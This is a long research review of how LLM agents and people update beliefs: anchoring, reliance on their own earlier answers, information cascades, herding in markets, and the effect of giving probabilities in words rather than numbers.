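Huang and colleagues put the usual human index at 0.4 to 0.6, so most of these models seem about as anchored as people or a little less. The averages somewhat overstate the effect because they ignore the direction of each shift, so random shifts in opposite directions don't cancel. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) also found mostly positive anchoring effects in six open models, with large differences between models.

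Some of this pull may be sensible. A question about whether there are more than 2,500 fjords suggests that 2,500 is in the right region, and Huang and colleagues deliberately chose questions whose answers models were unlikely to know. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, on both general knowledge and invented quantities. The median index was exactly 0 for general knowledge and 0.90 to 1.01 for invented quantities, where the model roughly repeated the anchor. Bose points out that the anchor was the only information available for the invented quantities, so using it is arguably rational. The slot-machine test is cleaner, and the effect was rare there in the strongest model.

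Probability words fall between these extremes, since models assign "rarely" a meaning, but not a fixed one. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) reports Owusu and Feldman's finding that models with low confidence in an answer are easier to anchor, even when the answer is right. If this holds for probability words, anchoring should be strongest for words like "possible", which have no single established meaning.

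The reasoning models in the table are less anchored than the others, but they also differ in size and training. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) made a fairer comparison by pairing models from the same family and, for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, switching reasoning on and off in the same model. In five management scenarios, all seven models' answers shifted towards the anchor, by an average of 16% of the answer scale. More reasoning did not reliably reduce the shift. However, the test was limited to five scenarios, and GPT-5.1 used only about 117 reasoning tokens regardless of how many it was allowed.

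General warnings did little to reduce anchoring in models, as in people. When Huang and colleagues asked two models to think carefully, the share of anchored questions rose slightly in both. Telling gpt-oss-120B that it was in a study of anchoring bias left Bose's index near 1. Kraishan's instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering lowered anchoring in all five scenarios, but the reduction was only 1.5% of the scale and could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

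### The pull of a model's own answer

A model can be much less likely to change its answer when it can see what it answered before. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave them advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy. Before the final choice, the prompt either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx". Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13% of cases when the first answer was shown and 33% when it was hidden. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence, although it provided no new evidence.

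The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model. Gemma then changed its answer in 33% of cases with the first answer visible and 31% with it hidden, so it wasn't simply following any visible answer. In an easy task about even numbers, it usually abandoned a wrong answer that the prompt presented as its own, which shows that it wasn't copying blindly either.

Kumaran and colleagues also found the opposite error. When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, while supporting advice had about the right effect. For example, a model that is 75% confident should drop to 56% when an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, but an overreaction of this size would take it to 27%. An agent may therefore hold on to a guess too firmly when nobody challenges it and drop it too readily when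 another agent disagrees.

Newer models also seem to do worse when they can see their own earlier answers. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models that built on their earlier answers with models that answered afresh each time. On open-ended questions, the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.33 to almost zero by the second fresh attempt, but stayed at 0.33 when it built on its answers. In *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026), earlier replies still affected Qwen3 8B's final answer after all the evidence had arrived. Masking those replies helped when the model had settled on a wrong answer earlier. A guess inside the reasoning text may also affect the final answer, since *Value Leakage* (2026) suggests that reasoning models probably anchor on their first estimate.

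### An experiment with probability words

No published experiment appears to test whether models hold on to their guesses for probability words in an updating task. Kumaran and colleagues studied choices between two options, and Li and colleagues gave the rate as a number. An experiment based on the recruiter's example could fill this gap. Every agent would read the same prompt with the word "rarely", read the ten records, and then estimate the rate for unqualified candidates and the probability that a new candidate is qualified. Some agents would first state a percentage for "rarely", some would receive one from the experimenter, and the rest would neither state nor receive one.

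The supplied percentage should be random, say 5% or 30%, and the agent should be told that it is, because otherwise it could reasonably treat the number as a hint about the writer's meaning. A Bayesian's final estimate would then be the same after either number. If the estimates averaged 17% and 22%, the anchoring index would be 0.2, which is the 5-point gap between the estimates divided by the 25-point gap between the supplied numbers.

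The experimenter could ask agents to state a guess, then hide it from half of them before showing them the records. If the final estimate averages 13% with the guess visible and 20% with it hidden, seeing the guess is keeping the agents' estimates closer to it. Other agents could receive the same guesses labelled as another model's. Another model's guess about what "rarely" means is weak evidence, but an agent's own guess gives it no new evidence, so it would be an error for agents to be pulled more strongly by their own guesses.

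*Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) warns that comparing a change with its own starting value can produce spurious patterns. If an agent's readings of "rarely" vary at random around 10%, a reading of 15% will tend to be followed by a lower one, even without new evidence. Whether agents with higher first guesses revise more should therefore not be the only test. The experiment should also run with reasoning both on and off, because a reasoning agent may write down a guess that nobody requested.

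Varying the number of records would help distinguish an agent that gives its guess a lot of weight from one that refuses to revise it. After 50 records with 20 good impressions, an agent that started at 10% should reach 31% if it treated that guess as worth 20 cases, and 27% if it treated it as worth 40. An agent still near 10% would be treating its guess as a fact.

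## Private signals in groups and markets

An agent in a group can learn from what the other agents do as well as from its own signal. Suppose several recruiters consider the same candidate in turn, and each sees the earlier recruiters' decisions but not their impressions. If the first recruiter makes an offer, the second can infer that the first had a good impression. Bayes' rule treats this as one more piece of evidence:

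posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of own signal × likelihood ratio of the others' choices

The last term is hard to work out, because a choice reveals the chooser's signal only if the signal affected the choice. For example, an offer from a recruiter who hires everyone has a likelihood ratio of 1. So an agent needs to know how reliable the others' signals were and what the others had seen when they decided.

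### How a cascade starts

Suppose a candidate is as likely to be qualified as not, and each recruiter's impression is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. A good impression multiplies the odds that the candidate is qualified by 7/3, and a bad one multiplies them by 3/7. Each recruiter makes an offer if the probability that the candidate is qualified is above 50%, declines if it is below 50%, and follows their own impression if it is exactly 50%.

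The first recruiter has a good impression and makes an offer. If the second also has a good impression, the odds are (7/3)², or 5.4 (a probability of 84%), and the second makes an offer too. If the second has a bad impression, the two impressions cancel and the second declines. Others can therefore infer the second recruiter's impression from the decision.

Now suppose that the first two have both made offers and the third has a bad impression. The odds are

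7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7/3

or a probability of 70%, so the third makes an offer despite the bad impression. They would also have made one after a good impression, so their offer tells the fourth recruiter nothing, and the fourth is in the same position as the third. This is an information cascade. Every later recruiter makes an offer, and the group never learns more than the first two impressions. Arghal, He and colleagues (2025), in *Steering the Herd*, give the general rule. A cascade begins when the probability implied by the earlier choices alone rises above the accuracy of the next agent's signal, or falls below one minus that accuracy. Here, 84% is above 70%.

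Joining the cascade is the best choice for each recruiter, but the group can still go wrong. The first two recruiters are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. Otherwise their impressions cancel out, and the next two recruiters start afresh. The cascade is therefore right 49 times out of 58, or 84% of the time. If 40 recruiters pooled their impressions, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

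In this example, a vague description of the signals' accuracy doesn't change anyone's decision if all impressions are equally reliable, because two offers outweigh one bad impression whether "reliable" means 55% or 90%. The wording does affect beliefs, since the probability after two offers is 60% in the first case and 99% in the second. It can also affect decisions when some agents' impressions are more reliable than others'. Suppose the third recruiter's impression is "very reliable" while the others' are right 70% of the time. If "very reliable" means 80%, the probability after a bad impression is 58% and the recruiter makes an offer. If it means 90%, the probability is 38% and the recruiter declines.

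In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt had students play a game of this kind with signals that were right two-thirds of the time. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the earlier choices made one possible. So the students usually, but not always, joined a cascade when doing so was correct under Bayes' rule.

### Weighing advisers against one's own signal

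*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) adapts this game to measure how much weight models give each source. Nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, made a medical diagnosis, assessed a legal case and classified an investment. They received one private signal and the decisions of one to three advisers. Within each setting, the prompt assigned the same accuracy to the private signal and every adviser.

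A weight of 1 in the table means the models moved their log odds as far as Bayes' rule requires. The last two columns convert the weights into the signal accuracy at which a Bayesian would have moved as far as the models did.

| Setting and stated accuracy | Weight on own signal | Weight on an adviser | Own signal treated as | Adviser treated as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal, 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 54% | 58% |
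| Medical, 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 60% | 61% |
| Investment, 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 67% | 65% |

The weight the models gave their own signal didn't rise steadily with its accuracy. It was lowest in the medical case and almost the same in the other two. The models gave advisers far too much weight in the legal case and too little in the other two. The paper interprets this as a shift from weighing evidence to following the crowd when the evidence is poor.

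The last column suggests a simpler explanation for much of the pattern: the models don't distinguish enough between weak and strong evidence, so they overweight the weak and underweight the strong. The advisers' stated accuracy ranged over 15 percentage points, but the models behaved as if it ranged over only 7. The practical effect in the legal case was small. When the correct posterior was 65%, the models' average confidence was 68%.

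Some preference for advisers remains, though, because the models' own signal was just as accurate as each adviser's. When the evidence balanced exactly, the models followed their own signal 40% of the time in the legal case, 54% in the medical case and 61% in the investment case. A Bayesian would be indifferent, so none of these choices is an error in itself. We can't tell whether the differences come from signal accuracy or the setting, because each accuracy level appeared in only one setting. Labelling the advisers as humans or AIs made no difference.

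The prompt gave each adviser's accuracy, so the models didn't have to infer what the advisers had seen. The experiment therefore measures how models weigh evidence from others, but not how they reason about a sequence of choices.

In *Bridging Expectation Signals*, Wang and Liu (2026) compared news about the agent with news about the whole economy. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 played either a household forecasting its income or a chief executive forecasting profits. Every agent started with an expected growth rate of 3%, then learned of a 5% rise or fall in its own income or its firm's performance, and a 5% rise or fall in national GDP.

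Over 720 trials, the household and executive agents both gave more weight to the individual news. GPT-4o's households gave it a weight of 0.65, compared with 0.54 for GDP, while DeepSeek-V3's households gave weights of 0.40 and 0.39. This preference is reasonable, since a household's own income is probably better evidence about its future income than GDP is. The executives gave both kinds of news more weight than the households did.

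Wang and Liu also conclude that the agents discounted their prior, since GPT-4o's households gave it a weight of only 0.48. However, every trial started from a prior of 3%, so the data can't show how the agents would have responded to a different one, and the estimated weight is just the average answer divided by 3%. GPT-4o's households gave an average answer of 1.4% because they reacted more strongly to bad news than to good. Two pieces of good news raised their forecast by 4 points, while two pieces of bad news lowered it by 8. The low weight may therefore reflect pessimism rather than neglect of the prior.

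Wang and Liu then trained Qwen 2.5 7B on a rule whose weights for the prior and the two pieces of news added up to 1. The trained households' weights added up to 1.59, which Wang and Liu interpret as a remaining bias. But three of the four average answers (6%, 4% and 2%) are exactly what an agent would get by starting from the full 3% prior and adding 40% of the income change and 20% of the GDP change. That is a sensible way to treat news about changes, and it doesn't require the weights to add up to 1.

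### Buyers who resist the herd

Arghal and colleagues had agents running on EXAONE Deep 32B, an open model from the Korean company LG, decide in turn whether to buy a new car that was equally likely to be good or bad. Each agent saw the earlier decisions and received a private message about the car, and a planner controlled how informative the message was.

Before running the sequences, the researchers measured how the model's belief changed after a single signal. Compared with Bayes' rule, the model reacted too little to signals that agreed with its prior and too much to signals that went against it. As a result, it needed a stronger public belief than a Bayesian would before it ignored its own signal.

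Base-rate neglect produces the same pattern, so it alone could explain all three departures. Suppose the earlier choices imply an 80% chance that the car is good, and the next agent gets a bad signal that is right 70% of the time. A Bayesian would lower its estimate to 63% and buy, while an agent that gives the prior half its proper weight would lower it to 46% and decline.

The error may also come partly from how the agents read the messages. Arghal and colleagues describe the precision of each message as known, but the agents' prompt in their appendix contains only the message, a text of up to 100 words written by another model. An agent given that prompt had to judge the signal's strength from the wording. This seems feasible, because a model that estimated the precision of 6,000 such messages was off by only 2.5 percentage points on average. But the simulation doesn't show whether the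 agents would have behaved differently if the prompt had given the precision as a number.

Arghal and colleagues also checked whether the model's choices followed its stated beliefs. When a purchase paid off only if the car was good, the model nearly always bought if its stated probability of a good car was above 50% and declined if it was below. They then offered to sell it, at a range of prices, a payment of one unit if the car was good. It mostly accepted when the price was below its stated probability and refused when the price was above. This is a fairly easy test because the model states its belief first, and if it can still see that belief, it only has to compare two numbers. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) similarly finds that in simulated markets, AI traders' stated expectations carry over into their trades more directly than people's do.

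The agents' departures from Bayesian updating slowed the group's learning. In one example with a bad car, Bayesian agents' public belief that the car was good fell quickly towards zero, while the LLM agents' belief fell more slowly because they overreacted to the occasional favourable message. A planner's policy that was optimal for Bayesian agents also worked less well on the LLM agents.

Resistance to cascades can help a group in the long run, however. Suppose each recruiter in the earlier example gives their own impression twice its proper weight when it contradicts the others' choices. After two offers, a recruiter with a bad impression estimates a 50% chance that the candidate is qualified, and declines. A cascade now needs a lead of three decisions instead of two, so it is based on more evidence and is correct 93% of the time instead of 84%. But the recruiter who declines after two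 offers is probably making a mistake, because the candidate has a 70% chance of being qualified.

### Traders facing a moving price

Whether an agent should follow the crowd also depends on what it costs to do so. Suppose an asset is worth either 0 or 100, and each trader has a signal that is right 70% of the time. If the price stays at 50, a trader with a bad signal who has seen two purchases values the asset at 70 and should buy, just as the third recruiter should make an offer. If the price instead rises to 84 to reflect the two purchases, the same trader should follow the signal and sell, so a price that adjusts fully prevents cascades.

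In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) of the US Federal Reserve reran an experiment of this kind, originally run with 32 finance professionals in London. The traders in their version ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. Each trader stated what it would do after a good signal and after a bad one, which shows directly whether the signal affected its choice.

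When the price adjusted fully, the AI traders bought on a good signal and sold on a bad one in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. The AI traders never did the reverse, while the professionals did so in 3.4% of decisions. Across versions of the experiment, the AI traders followed their signals 61% to 97% of the time and the professionals 46% to 51%. Cascades accounted for 0 to 9% of the AI traders' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'. When the AI traders ignored their signals and traded, they tended to go against the crowd.

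In the version with a fully adjusting price, a trader that looked only at its own signal and ignored the price and the other trades would get every decision right, so a high score doesn't show that the traders were Bayesian. A better test is the version in which the price adjusts too slowly, which sometimes makes following the crowd, or herding, optimal. In that version, the AI traders' written explanations showed that they relied too heavily on their own signals and failed to recognise the information in the trading history. Telling them when herding was optimal made them herd more often, but they remained reluctant.

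The models made a different error when Hansen and Lee changed the signal colours from white and blue to red for good news and green for bad. They then gave very few rational responses, although the prompt explained what each colour meant. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may not make this mistake. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that no experiment has tested whether AI agents herd more when markets are under stress.

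### Markets that need reasoning about others

In the herding experiments, an agent has to infer what a few earlier choices reveal. Galanis (2026) made this inference progressively harder in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*. Three traders bet on whether a company's profits would exceed a target. The answer depended on three yes-or-no signals, each equally likely to be yes or no. The signals contained no noise, so the three traders together always had enough information to know the answer.

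The traders took turns, and an automated market maker changed the price after each trade. Under its pricing formula, a trader who cares only about the current round gains most by moving the price to their own probability of "Yes". The price after each turn therefore works as a measure of that trader's belief and gives a benchmark for each trader, shown in the third column of the table. The last two columns show the share of markets that ended within 10 percentage points of the truth, for the four strongest teams of January 2026 and for four teams of more capable models in April.

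| Structure | Rule and actual signals | Correct prices in turn | January | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes if at least two signals are yes; all three are | 75%, 100%, 100% | 66% | 81% |
| Medium | Yes if all three are yes; the third is no | 25%, 50%, 0% | 87% | 100% |
| Hard | Yes if all three are yes; all three are | 25%, 50%, 100% | 44% | 51% |
| Very hard | Yes if exactly two are yes; all three are | 50%, 50%, 0% | 22% | 17% |

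In the first three structures, each trader sees one signal. In the very hard one, each trader sees the other two traders' signals but not the signal with their own number, as in the puzzle where people see every hat except their own. The first trader sees two yeses, so the answer depends on the missing signal and the price should be 50%. A trader who saw two noes would have set the price at 0%, so everyone now knows that the second and third signals aren't both no.

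The second trader sees that the first and third signals are yes, and should also leave the price at 50%. If the third signal had been no, the second trader could have inferred that the second signal was yes, and would have moved the price to 100% or 0%. The third trader can therefore infer from the unchanged price that the third signal is yes. All three signals are yes, so the answer is no, and the third trader should move the price to 0%. This requires the third trader to work out what the second trader would have inferred from the first trader's price.

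Across all twelve January teams, which used models such as GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, the typical market probability for the right answer was almost 100% in the easy and medium structures, 73% in the hard structure and 50% in the very hard one. Galanis concludes that the agents struggle when a problem needs more than two levels of reasoning about others, which is close to the limit researchers have found in people.

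The April teams used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the very hard structure, they were right no more often than the January teams, but badly wrong less often. The share of markets that ended near the wrong extreme fell from 30% for all the January teams to 10% for the April teams, and the share that ended near 50% rose from 38% to 66%. Each trader would set a price of 50% from their own two signals alone, so the stronger models seem to have read their own signals correctly and learned little from the price. Labs have released more capable models since April, so this result may be out of date.

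Model quality had a similar effect within the January teams. Teams with higher scores on a general index of model ability made smaller errors on average, but their typical market was no more accurate. Their average error was smaller because they avoided the few failures in which a market put almost all the probability on the wrong answer.

Galanis also ran a second wave of 1,728 markets with the same models, adding feedback to their prompts that summarised what had and hadn't mattered in the first 1,772. The feedback didn't measurably improve accuracy. Allowing public comments didn't help either, although honest comments would have revealed the answer in every structure. The traders wrote about twice as much in their private notes as in public, and they hid their signals more in the harder structures. A trader who profits from others' mistakes has a reason to hide its signal, so other traders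 have a reason to discount the comments.

The opening price was set at 30%, 50% or 70% regardless of the answer, and it had no detectable effect on average. In the very hard structure, however, the worst fifth of markets ended further from the truth when the opening price had been closer to it, which is the opposite of what anchoring would produce.

### Misread signals and misread choices

A wrong belief in a group can come from misreading one's own signal or from misjudging what other agents' choices reveal. Hansen and Lee's reversed colours caused traders to misread their own signals, since a trader can know that red means good news without reasoning about other traders. The wrong prices in Galanis's very hard structure look more like failures to reason about others.

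Comparing his medium and hard structures gives the best evidence for telling these errors apart. The two structures differ only in the signal of the third trader, who always moves last. In the medium structure, that trader sees a no and knows the answer without considering the other traders. In the hard structure, the trader sees a yes and has to infer the other two signals from the prices. The April teams got every medium market right but only 51% of the hard ones, so their difficulty was with the other traders' information, not their own.

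This comparison leaves two questions open. Before anyone sees a signal, the probability of "No" is 7 in 8 under this rule, so a team that always bet on "No" would get every medium market right and every hard one wrong. The third trader may also have seen misleading prices, if the first two traders didn't move the price to 25% and then 50%. An experimenter could settle the second question by having a program make the first two trades at the correct prices.

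Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, use two benchmarks to separate the errors. They asked Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, for 1,084 beliefs about an opponent's hand in two-player poker. One benchmark used only the cards, and the other also used the opponent's actions. The model's beliefs were closer to the first, as if it had partly ignored those actions, but the difference was only 0.014 on a distance scale from 0 to about 1.

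The model made a much larger error in estimating how common weak hands are, giving them a probability of 17% when the correct figure was 66%. Ilanyan and Jain call this severe base-rate neglect. The model's updates were also three to six times too large, and their size had almost no relation to the strength of the evidence (a correlation of about 0.06). These problems would cause errors even if the model's predictions of the opponent's play were perfect.

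A cleaner experiment would ask the same agent for its belief under three conditions. For example, the agent could be the third recruiter, who has a bad impression after two offers. The correct answer is 30% if the prompt gives only the agent's own impression, and 70% if it also states the first two recruiters' good impressions. The answer is still 70% if the prompt states their two offers instead, because the offers reveal the impressions. An agent that answers 30%, 70% and 50% in these conditions reads and combines signals correctly but infers too little from choices. An agent that answers 45% in the first condition misreads its own signal.

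Repeating each condition with "fairly reliable" in place of 70% would show where vague wording causes errors. The experiments above don't show this because Galanis used noiseless signals, while Hansen and Lee and the conformity experiment stated the accuracy as a number. The hiring vote put probabilities in words, but it recorded votes rather than beliefs at each step.

### Agents that share a model

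Groups are useful partly because individual errors tend to cancel out. Errors cancel less when every agent runs on the same model, as in the hiring vote, because the agents are likely to misread the same phrase in the same way.

Suppose each of 40 agents has a signal that is right 70% of the time and misreads it 10% of the time, taking good for bad or bad for good. If the misreadings are independent, each agent's report is right 66% of the time, and the majority is still right about 98% of the time. If all 40 agents misread their signals in the same cases, the majority is right only 90% of the time. Adding agents would improve the 98% figure but not the 90% one.

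Mixing models may reduce this problem. In Galanis's January markets, teams whose members differed more in ability made smaller errors in the worst fifth of markets, though not on average or in the typical market. But only four of the twelve teams were mixed, and the study measured variety by the spread in the models' index scores, which doesn't show whether the models make different mistakes. Different models may also share habits. We can't tell from the conformity experiment whether its nine models did, because the analysis estimated a single set of weights for all of them. The models did differ in their confidence and in how often they chose the likelier answer.

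An agent that knows it shares a model with the others should account for this when it interprets their choices. In the example with shared misreadings, even unanimous agreement among a thousand agents can't justify a probability above 90%, because there is always a one-in-ten chance that they all made the same mistake.

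## How models compare with people

Some researchers now run experiments on language models instead of people, because models are quicker and cheaper. In a study of belief, the model has to make the same mistakes as people, so one that follows Bayes' rule perfectly would be a poor substitute. Psychologists and economists have sixty years of evidence on how people update their beliefs, and a few researchers have recently given models the same tasks.

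### Judging which urn the balls came from

Most of the human experiments use urns or something similar, because the experimenter can then fix every probability. In Phillips and Edwards's 1966 design, participants know the mix of coloured chips in two bags, see some chips from one bag, and judge which bag it was. Grether preferred such designs to the psychologists' stories about people's occupations. *Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) quotes his complaint that verbal descriptions make it hard to control what information people receive. The same complaint applies to tests that give agents information in words.

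Grether later ran a version of his test with El-Gamal on students in California. Cage A held two balls marked N for every ball marked G, and cage B held equal numbers. In some rounds the experimenter used cage A only if a die showed 1 or 2, which made the prior for A one third. The students saw six balls, each drawn and then put back, and chose the likelier cage. Suppose four of the six are N, which is exactly the mix in cage A. Then

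posterior odds for A = 1/2 × (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)² / (1/2)⁶ = 1/2 × 1.40 = 0.70

Cage A therefore has a probability of 41%, so the right choice is B. Someone who ignores the prior and judges by resemblance, which Kahneman and Tversky called the representativeness heuristic, wrongly chooses A. In Grether's formula, a person makes this mistake if they weight the sample more than about twice as heavily as the prior.

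Mu and colleagues reanalysed the choices of 221 of these students. A perfect Bayesian would have picked the right cage 70% of the time. The students' expected success rate was about 65%, or 93% of the Bayesian rate, a ratio Mu and colleagues call decision efficiency. This ratio makes the students' performance look somewhat better than it was, because random guessing would score 71%. Their success rate was about three quarters of the way from that of random guessing to that of a perfect Bayesian. Paying them for correct answers made no significant difference.

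In the statistical model that Mu and colleagues prefer, the average student gave the sample a weight of 2.38 and the prior a weight of 1.86. A model with a different assumption about random error fits less well but gives weights of 1.05 and 0.97, which are statistically indistinguishable from Bayes' rule. Choices alone are therefore a poor guide to the absolute weights. When Mu and colleagues allowed for different types of student, about half gave the sample roughly twice the weight of the prior. Those students would have seen the example above as close to 50-50.

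Experiments that ask for probabilities usually find that people update too little. Benjamin's (2018) review, *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, calls underinference "by far the dominant direction of bias". Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022), in *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*, summarise earlier work as showing that people tend to underweight both the prior and the evidence. This is compatible with the California result, because someone who gives the prior a weight of 0.4 and the evidence a weight of 0.8 underweights both but still gives the evidence twice the weight of the prior.

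An average weight on the prior may also describe hardly anyone, because people differ widely in how they use base rates. Kong and colleagues collected predictions for tens of thousands of combinations of priors and likelihoods. Some participants ignored the base rate, some applied Bayes' rule, and some repeated the base rate. In the paper's example of a disease that affects 15% of people, these groups would answer 80%, 41% and 15% respectively after a positive test.

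### Weak signals and strong signals

Benjamin's conclusion that people update too little depends on which signals experimenters chose. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found no signal less than 60% accurate in his list of more than 500 experimental conditions with symmetric signals about two states. They therefore tested 500 people online with signals ranging from barely informative to about 95% accurate. Each participant saw a card from one of two equally likely decks and stated the probability of each deck.

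People moved too far after weak signals and not far enough after strong ones. Augenblick and colleagues fitted a curve to the answers, in which people treat a signal's log likelihood ratio S as if it were

0.88 × S^0.76

The table gives the posteriors this curve implies from an even prior. The last column is the weight on the evidence in Grether's formula.

| Signal accuracy, and correct posterior | Posterior on the fitted curve | Weight on the evidence |
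|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 1.9 |
| 55% | 56% | 1.3 |
| 64% | 64% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 76% | 0.8 |
| 90% | 83% | 0.7 |
| 95% | 88% | 0.7 |

In a later version of the paper, Augenblick and colleagues explain that people know which way to update but not exactly how far. On this account, people sense the strength of a signal imprecisely, much as they sense the weight of an object. To compensate, they shift their estimate towards the strength they expect a typical signal to have. A weak signal then seems stronger than it is, and a strong one seems weaker.

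Several results fit this explanation. People who scored higher on a short test of careful reasoning made smaller errors in both directions, as did people who had already played more rounds. People whose answers were more erratic made larger errors. Augenblick and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that people misjudge probabilities near 50% in general. They used signals with one likelihood close to 50% and the other well away from it, and found no systematic effect of the likelihood near 50%.

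The pattern also appears where more money is at stake. Prices in betting on more than 20,000 sporting events and in options on the S&P 500 share index moved too much when the outcome was far off and news was weak, and too little close to the outcome, when news was more informative.

In *Fooling Yourself* (2026), participants similarly overreacted to informative signals, especially those that confirmed what they already believed. Each of these signals should have moved the log odds by 0.41, as a signal with 60% accuracy does. Participants' existing beliefs also drifted towards 50%, a form of base-rate neglect.

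If the curve also holds for biased signals, a typical person would do well on the recruiter's biased problem, because both signals are close to the strength that people judge correctly. They would answer 58% after a good impression and 34% after a bad one, when the correct answers are 57% and 33%. The unbiased version would expose the error, because a typical person would say 76% instead of 80%. For models, by contrast, the biased version is the better test.

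### Answering and deciding in words

The psychologist Zimmer argued in the 1980s that people should update their beliefs better when they express probabilities in words, because language for uncertainty is much older than probability theory and having to give numbers forces people to think in an unfamiliar way. *What Uncertainty Judgments Can Tell About the Underlying Subjective Probabilities* reports that verbal judgements reduced conservatism and were sensitive to base rates.

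*A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) describes a 1990 study in which Rapoport, Wallsten, Erev and Cohen repeated Zimmer's updating task with better controls. Each participant gave posteriors in words in one session and in numbers in another, and was paid for accuracy. Participants chose their own words. The researchers then measured how well each of a person's 14 to 16 favourite phrases described each probability, so that they could score a phrase such as "fairly likely" by what that person meant by it. The results were complicated, but words and numbers were about equally accurate.

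In that experiment, the participants knew the exact priors and likelihoods and used words only for their answers. With the recruiter's worded prompt, the agent receives words and is asked for a number. Wallsten and Budescu cite betting experiments as evidence on how people use probabilities they receive in words. In one of them, people did slightly better when the probabilities were numbers, winning 1.2% more and losing 4.7% less.

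Erev and Cohen had sports writers and broadcasters use both words and numbers to forecast events in basketball games, such as which of two players would score more. Students then ranked bets using only these forecasts, and their expected winnings were the same with words as with numbers. The experts preferred to give their opinions in words, but most students preferred to receive numbers. Of the students, 47% wanted to speak in words and hear numbers, which Erev and Cohen call the preference paradox. In a later survey of 442 students, 35% had this pair of preferences and almost nobody had the reverse.

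People can win as much with words as with numbers and still use the two differently. In an experiment by González-Vallejo and colleagues, the bets with better odds had smaller prizes. People's rankings of the bets followed the odds when the odds were in numbers, and the prizes when the odds were in words. Wallsten and Budescu conclude that people give less weight to less precise information. They also propose that people keep a vague sense of a phrase while forming a judgement and settle on one value only when they have to act. The R1 agents in the hiring vote seem instead to have turned each phrase into a single value before they updated.

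Words also change how people combine opinions. In *Combining Probability Forecasts*, Mislavsky and Gaertig ran eight studies with 7,334 participants and found that people tend to average numerical forecasts, so if two advisers both say 60%, they conclude 60%. But when both advisers say "likely", people are more inclined to conclude "very likely". *Combining verbal forecasts* (2022) describes the same effect for low probabilities, with two forecasts of "rather unlikely" shifting people towards "quite unlikely".

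Which response is right depends on what the advisers saw. If both started from even odds and each had an independent private signal, each forecast of 60% carries a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Together they give odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69%, so the people who heard words were right to go above 60%, and those who averaged should have done so too. If both advisers saw the same signal, the answer is 60% and averaging is correct. A human reader might therefore combine two reports better in words than in numbers when they come from agents with separate private signals.

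The difference between words and numbers may disappear when two people exchange judgments. In *The Metacognitive Sensitivity of Verbal Expressions of Confidence in a Perceptual Decision*, participants judged something they saw, then revised their answer after learning a partner's choice and confidence. They revised equally well whether the partner expressed confidence in words or numbers.

### Vague priors and signals of unknown reliability

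Chan and colleagues made a prior vague without using words. Participants played a manager who had to judge whether a project had succeeded. They saw a grid of 100 black and white squares, with each white square standing for a successful project. In one condition, the grid appeared for a quarter of a second, and in the other, participants had up to 30 seconds and could count the squares. The computer then picked a project at random and gave the result of a test that was right 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the participant.

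After a brief glimpse, people gave the prior less weight and the test result more. A Bayesian would use the same weights in both conditions. Some of the difference could come from practice, because every participant did the brief condition first.

People give a signal less weight when its reliability is vague. In Liang's experiments, they reacted less to a source that might be good or poor than to one of known medium accuracy. Augenblick and colleagues found a possible reason when they tested a signal whose accuracy was equally likely to be 49.5% or 81.7%. A Bayesian would treat this signal as 65.6% accurate, the average of the two. The results suggest that people distort each possible accuracy separately, which would produce a posterior of about 63% on the fitted curve.

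In *Hard-to-Interpret Signals*, Epstein and Halevy (2024) compared people who received signals of known accuracy with people whose signals could be interpreted in several ways. The ambiguous signals significantly increased departures from Bayesian updating. People's attitude to ambiguity in the signal was also related to their attitude to ambiguity in the prior, so some of the departures may reflect a general dislike of unknown odds.

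These results suggest that, in the recruiter's problem, people would show more base-rate neglect if only the prior were in words, and more conservatism if only the likelihoods were. Han and colleagues put both into words at once, so they could not have separated the two effects even if wording had clearly changed the votes.

Kovach and colleagues studied messages with no stated reliability. They showed 377 US residents photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. An AI assistant then gave a recommendation, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. Across 60,252 pairs of answers, participants moved their answers towards the recommendation by an average of 7 percentage points.

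How much people changed their estimates depended on their starting belief in a way that Bayes' rule doesn't predict. After an "over 21" message, people who already put the probability above about 62% hardly changed their estimates on average, while those who had been confident that the person was under 21 changed theirs most. With a likelihood ratio of 3, a Bayesian would go from 50% to 75%, but from 5% to only 14%.

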